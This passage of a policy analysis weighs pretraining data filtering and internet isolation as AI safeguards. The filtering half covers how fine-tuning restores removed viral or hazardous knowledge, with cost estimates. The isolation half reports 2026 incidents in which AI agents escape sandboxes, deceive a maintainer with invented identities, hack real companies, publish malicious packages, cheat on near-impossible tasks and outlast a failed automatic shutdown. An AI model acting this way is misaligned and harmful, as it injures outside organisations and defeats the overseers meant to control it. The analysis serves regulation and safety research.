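| Strict, then mild in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Mild throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the strict filter removed only about two-fifths of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. General ability hardly changed, and two of the filtered models had slightly higher averages than the unfiltered one.

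Anthropic found a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a "medium" model, whose size they did not disclose. Its score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would score, and the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above that. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly.

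Chen and colleagues also had trouble predicting which filter would work. Their most accurate classifier on sample documents was a large model that was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. When they used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the trained model's hazardous score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the sample documents, which a model had written, differed too much from real web text. A regulator who approved filters by their accuracy on samples could be misled in the same way, so testing the models trained on the filtered data would be safer.

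### Larger models and finer filters

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering still works as models grow. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so Rathi and Radford instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

One study compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases inside them. Deleting words and phrases can remove fragments about a subject from otherwise unrelated text. Models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

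On medical text, the largest model trained without medical documents did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens instead of whole documents widened this compute gap to more than 7,000-fold. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but lost little or nothing on other subjects. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

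Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, because unfiltered models improved quickly at medicine as they grew, while filtered ones fell further behind. Ethan Roland and colleagues found the same trend in a 2026 experiment on language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to know a subject to refuse questions about it. After identical refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

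These results concern factual knowledge and may not apply to behaviour such as insulting people. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which were trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist later fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn a precise scientific fact from a few documents but need no special knowledge to be rude. If so, there is less evidence that filtering works for some of the content that China's standard restricts, such as discriminatory language, than for hazardous biology.

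### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the material its developers left out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with their own models, using scientific papers on the removed subjects. Earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard.

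That is a large improvement over other safeguards, but 305 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the text the models originally trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in chip rental.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that data could be the real obstacle. The papers they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, including the test questions. They suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Dangerous data could be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute, but nobody has measured how much effort it would take.

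An attacker also needs some technical skill, though perhaps less than before. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models could help attackers remove safeguards from open-weight biological models. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

### Biological models trained without viruses

Suitable training data for DNA and protein models is often public. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans, out of its training data. Two teams then tried to restore the missing capability.

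Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. They then tested how well it predicted the effects of mutations in a virus absent from its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than guessing, the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and a tool built for the task scored 0.8. The fine-tuned model also predicted 12 viral genomes held back from training better than the original did, but its advantage on these genomes over a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria was not statistically significant.

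Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning restored a missing capability more easily when the new data closely matched the missing data. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on a virus's relatives in the same genus, using one H100 chip, Evo 2 could predict the missing species' genome about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Generalizing to a different genus in the same family was much harder. In one case, 1,000 steps of training lowered the model's uncertainty by only about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Restricting data on a single species would therefore achieve little if data on its close relatives stayed public.

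Some of the missing ability may be present before any fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues measured how well Evo 2 ranked mutations in viruses that infect humans, using a correlation in which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The model's own predictions scored 0.034. A simple formula fitted to its internal activity, using a few thousand laboratory measurements, scored about 0.16, close to the result for a protein model trained without such a filter. The researchers stress that this correlation is modest and that their results do not show a real-world threat.

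Neither team could compare Evo 2 with a version trained on the full data, so neither could measure how much ability the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with the protein model ESM-2. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on the full data and on datasets with various groups of viral proteins removed.

Filtering again had more effect on larger models. From the smallest version to the largest, the correlation for viral mutation predictions rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model but by only 0.071 in a model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. A single family accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral proteins, while filtering made almost no difference to mutation predictions for some others.

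Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost at most $79 and used less than half a percent as many tokens as the original training. The models became slightly worse at predicting other proteins.

Restoring the ability to predict viral proteins took roughly 30 to 80 times as much compute in the 3-billion-parameter model as in the 150-million-parameter one, although the model was only 20 times as large. Restoring it in a model 100 times larger still would cost about $8,000 if the cost grew in proportion to size from there, and more if it kept growing faster than size. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The trend is uncertain, however, because larger versions of their protein models needed a bigger fraction of the original training data to recover, while Rathi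 and Radford found the opposite in language models.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments may also need to control access to the models or to the dangerous data. Their results offer some support for controls such as the Biosecurity Data Levels. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the model generally got worse at those families and not at others, which suggests that it could not easily infer the missing information from the rest.

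However, extra training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap in viral mutation prediction between the largest filtered model and the original unfiltered one. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

### Looking up what the model never learned

A user can also restore missing knowledge without changing the model, by giving it a document. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The "closed-book" version gave the model only the question, while the "open-book" version also included the summary, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could still use a technical text.

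A search tool does much the same thing by finding the document for the user, whether on the live internet or in an offline cache.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may add little, because a person could search for the same information without the model. This is a good reply when the danger lies in a single fact, but it is weaker when a beginner needs help choosing between papers, understanding them and combining their findings. The open-book test did not measure that kind of help, because each answer was in the passage provided.

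Combining safeguards helps to some extent. One method, circuit breaking, changes a model after pre-training to disrupt how it processes harmful text. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering hazardous questions even when the prompt contained the answer, and adding it to a model trained on filtered data protected against more kinds of attack than either safeguard alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on hazardous material and also gave it the relevant passage, every defence they tested failed.

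A company that keeps a model on its own servers could train it without data on hazardous biology, then let only vetted scientists connect it to a restricted library of that material. It could also filter search results. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what the model reads, because users can give it any document they can find.

### Can a filter separate harmful data from useful data?

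The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that biological training data cannot be filtered precisely. Researchers struggle to determine which features of the data lead a neural network to a given prediction. They therefore cannot identify in advance which data points to remove so that a model cannot predict, for example, that a mutation makes a virus more harmful, while keeping those that help it confirm that a virus used to carry a vaccine is safe. The main option is to leave out large amounts of data, which the National Academies expect to hinder research.

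The experiments show that the damage outside the filtered subject can be small. Maiwald and colleagues' broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, which made up only 4.8% of the dataset, and predictions for other proteins hardly changed. A much narrower filter, covering proteins from viruses that infect humans, removed 0.11% of the data. In a model with 650 million parameters, it had nearly two-thirds as much effect on predictions for viral proteins as the broadest filter did.

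But these experiments did not test whether a filter can remove the dangerous parts of a subject and leave the useful parts, which is the National Academies' concern. Any loss of ability with viruses counted as a success, even the loss of abilities that vaccine researchers might want. Rathi and Radford likewise removed medicine as a whole, not just its harmful uses. The results show only that a filter can remove a whole subject without much damage to neighbouring ones.

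The National Academies' argument about biological datasets applies less strongly to ordinary text. An article usually makes its subject clear, whereas a protein sequence does not come with a description of everything a model might learn from it. Even so, Rathi and Radford warn that their classifier looks for text about a subject, which is not quite the same as text that teaches the ability. Some influential passages might not mention the subject at all.

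Developers could reduce the loss to legitimate users by offering a filtered model to the public and a full one to approved scientists. Some researchers are trying to produce both from a single training run by confining the hazardous knowledge to a small set of parameters, which the developer can then remove from the public version. Offering two versions would not help scientists who need an open-weight model, because releasing the full version's weights would make it available to everyone.

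### How far the results apply to frontier models

O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the largest of these for which the total compute is public, used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per model. That is below the EU's lowest threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took roughly 16,000 times as much compute as each of these models. The unfiltered models in the language experiments also had little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs once it could score 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, only four points more than always choosing the longest answer would score. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing.

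Multiple-choice questions mostly test whether a model knows a fact, not whether it could guide someone through a long project or work out why an experiment had failed. The scores of biological models are no easier to interpret. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such scores to the risk of real harm.

None of the studies tested a modern reasoning model, which might work out some of the missing knowledge from textbooks and related subjects. Encouragingly, filtering had more effect on larger models in each experiment that compared several sizes. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses or from a few documents they find through search.

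Every filter misses something. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter could compensate by deleting more text, but this would somewhat weaken the model's other abilities. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a study of filtering for quality rather than safety, found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. This ability might also help them learn from the hazardous text that a filter misses.

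If a reasoning model works out the missing steps, it will probably have to write out much of its reasoning, which would give the developer's monitoring software more chances to detect it. Rathi and Radford therefore expect filtering to remain useful for advanced models. The argument applies mainly to models on a company's own servers, since someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the monitor.

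The companies with enough computing power to test filtering on frontier models publish little about it. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that competition and copyright risks make them secretive. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model it released in 2025. Reflection reports more limited filtering for its much larger open-weight model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and plans to add filters for specific harms in future training.

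## Whether cutting the connection works, and what it costs

AI companies have published much more about internet access than about data filtering, because in 2026 several of their agents attacked real organisations during tests. The published accounts are case reports, and nobody compared the same agents with and without a connection. They still give some idea of when isolation works, because the incidents had different causes. In some, testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. In others, someone had left a connection open by mistake or the agents got past a block.

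### Access that testers gave on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well new models can hack. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a human attacker could do. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

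In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. In several cases, though, only human vigilance stopped the agent, and AISI doubts that vigilance would reliably stop a more capable one.

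Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. The other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits, but agents sometimes went beyond those limits even when the instructions were correct.

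AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. Its staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. AISI also set out to build finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

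Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases in which Claude models misused real websites. The models submitted a sensitive form, ran commands on a poorly secured server, accessed data that required payment or a token, and got around limits on their own web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. The cases support using controls outside the model to enforce even a read-only rule.

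### Connections left open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed an attack by its agents in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organisations. In each run, the model had to break into a fictional computer system and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left it with access.

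One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so that it was available. The model then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

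The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and, according to Anthropic, no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Further analysis suggested that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran part of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Developers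 therefore can't rely on a model to notice an open connection and avoid using it.

OpenAI had a very similar incident at Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that the test environment had internet access for realism, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. So one company might open a connection on purpose while the other assumes it is closed.

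### Agents that got past a block

The largest incident began with agents that were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they exploited flaws in the company's internal systems to get online and exchange messages. In July, during hacking tests, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

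METR (2026), working with the research organisation Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI missed chances to stop the agents. One of its teams had seen forbidden internet access in late May. After the agents caused an outage in early July, the security team fixed the flaws it knew about and let the tests resume. The agents were back online by 8 July, but the company did not begin shutting down the tests until 19 July.

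The agents were trying to cheat on a very hard test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules. Checking that every task has a legitimate solution might therefore prevent some incidents with few drawbacks, whether or not the agents are offline.

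OpenAI announced stronger network controls in August, but on 20 September another agent, working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet, sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first such breach OpenAI had reported since the August changes. He adds that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend.

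Monitoring software flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause an activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they can show it is a false alarm.

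### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models in frontier training now search a cached copy of the web. OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until it has better safeguards. It still allows some outside connections, which it needs to run and monitor its tests.

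OpenAI tested the new boundaries by having teams of its strongest models attack them, using hundreds of billions of tokens. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that agents escaped from some of the virtual machines that served as sandboxes, discovered new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed flaws and added monitoring. It says the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about yet.

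Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations on 9 October (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The change applies to evaluations, but some of the website cases Anthropic disclosed that day came from its employees' everyday use of Claude.

Anthropic had already made isolation the default in August for outside organisations that test unreleased models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks them to use a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and to check the setup before every evaluation. It also asks them to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. Being falsely told that they had no access may have helped lead the models in Anthropic's incidents to dismiss real systems as simulated. Testers can still get internet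 access for a particular evaluation, but Anthropic first wants to work out with them whether they can detect and stop a model that exceeds its instructions.

### What the changes cost

| Company | Known cost | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week pause, from late July, in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Isolation, security tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run still on hold in late August | Checks on safeguards and more evidence that the models were aligned |
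| OpenAI | 11-day pause in September | Fixing and testing the network boundary |
| OpenAI | Extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitors | Monitoring |
| Anthropic | Several weeks' pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning | Mainly real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes |
| Anthropic | Pauses in internal and external hacking tests | Stronger sandboxes, monitoring and rules for testers |
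| Anthropic | About 150 product engineers reassigned, and most new product features paused | A wider security, reliability and privacy drive that began in April |

OpenAI's two pauses total about 25 days, though they did not stop exactly the same work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is the source of the monitoring figure. It also mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar amount for them. If a company spent $100 million on the inference it monitored, a 20% overhead would add $20 million.

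Not all of this resulted from isolation. Anthropic reassigned its engineers before it knew about any of the incidents, partly because its models had become more attractive to thieves. Most of those teams had met their security goals by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

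Much of the delay also came from changing systems already in use. A developer that built its training around an offline cache from the start could avoid many of these pauses. It would still have to update the cache, and its models would get no practice on live websites. Neither company has quantified how much this weakens a model or how much less can be learned from testing it.

Testing the boundary could be expensive for a small developer. 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. But small developers can benefit from what large companies find. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and sandbox software that other companies use.

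### How often agents misbehaved

AISI found incidents in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first review found them in about one run in 23,500. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but the two organisations counted different things. AISI's agents had open internet access in every run, while Anthropic's total includes any run in which a model could have obtained it. AISI also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

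| Incident | Connection | What investigators counted | Time until someone raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Open on purpose | 10 of 122 runs | Up to three days |
| Anthropic, first three | Open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 runs | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, fourth | Open by mistake | 1 run, outside the first review | About seven months |
| OpenAI, July | Blocked | About 700 agents in the attack | Nearly eight weeks from the first unauthorised access to the security alert |
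| OpenAI, September | Blocked | 1 agent | 15 minutes |

Anthropic also simulated some of the conditions. In a hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that their environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

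Estimated rates of harm from connected agents range from a few thousandths of a percent to 80%, depending on the model, the task and what counts as harm, so no single rate describes how dangerous these agents are. An average over millions of ordinary runs would hide the few kinds of task that cause most of the harm.

### Whether the incidents bear on public products

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that the incidents don't reliably show how their released products behave, because the models were running without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the ChatGPT system prompt and software. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and that the safeguards in an automatic mode of its coding product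 would have blocked two of them.

These results come from the companies' own tests of incidents they already understood, so the safeguards might do worse against something new. One kind of Anthropic monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. If agents misbehaved in one of every 100 difficult runs, even a hundredfold improvement would leave 100 cases per million. However, most customers never ask for anything like a hacking test, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

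The evidence therefore supports isolation during training and testing much more strongly than keeping public products offline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly divides safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Open-weight models remain the exception, as they are for isolation.

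### What a ban on live access would have prevented

A ban would have prevented AISI's incident if AISI had followed it. The agents needed the internet partly to download tools, which AISI could have stored for them in advance. But an offline test might not have revealed that an agent would try to deceive real people, which AISI had never seen before. AISI learned this by exposing strangers to a risk they hadn't agreed to. A test with simulated people might have revealed some of the same behaviour.

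Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But a legal ban might have made no difference, because Anthropic already thought the tests were offline. A requirement to check the connection before every test would have been more useful.

In OpenAI's incidents, agents got past existing blocks. Stronger barriers and fewer connected services might have stopped them, but cutting off internet access alone would not have protected the company's own research cluster or kept agents from communicating inside it. Developers also have to separate agents from one another and from internal systems.

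OpenAI's offline training had been running for only about two months by early December. That is too short to show how well the new boundaries hold, especially as the models attacking them keep improving.

### What a regulator would need to measure

A regulator deciding whether to require isolation would first need to know how many runs had each degree of internet access. Developers would have to test the connections, because Anthropic's records of what it intended were wrong. Developers would also need a common definition of an incident. The US agencies' guidance on control incidents and near-misses is a starting point.

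Even with a common definition, a company that searches harder will find more incidents. Anthropic's first review missed its fourth incident, which it discovered only later, and a company that never looked could report none. Regulators would have to record how many transcripts each company searched and how it searched them, and plant known examples among the transcripts to see how many the search finds.

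They would also need enough runs. By a standard rule of thumb, if no incident occurs in a number of independent runs, the true rate is below three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. It would take about 37 clean runs to show that the rate was below AISI's 8%, and about 70,500 to show that it was below one in 23,500. Real runs share software, so a single flaw can affect hundreds of agents at once, as it did in July. Thousands of clean runs on one system may therefore be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

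For that reason, regulators should also have independent teams attack the boundary directly. The teams could report how much computing power they used before they found a way out, whether the monitors noticed, and how long the developer took to stop the agent. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut systems down, but the automatic shutdown OpenAI had in September failed, so a regulator would need to see a shutdown work in surprise drills.

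OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A regulator could ask for these measurements in that documentation and have outsiders check them.

Neither company has published a comparison that would show how much ability a model loses by training offline. A developer could make one by training two copies of a model in the same way, but giving one an offline cache and the other closely supervised access to live sites whose owners had agreed. It could also compare a model's behaviour in offline tests with its behaviour after release to find out what the tests miss. It would also have to record the delays, staff time and compute due to isolation separately from those due to other security work. The figures published so far mostly do not separate them.
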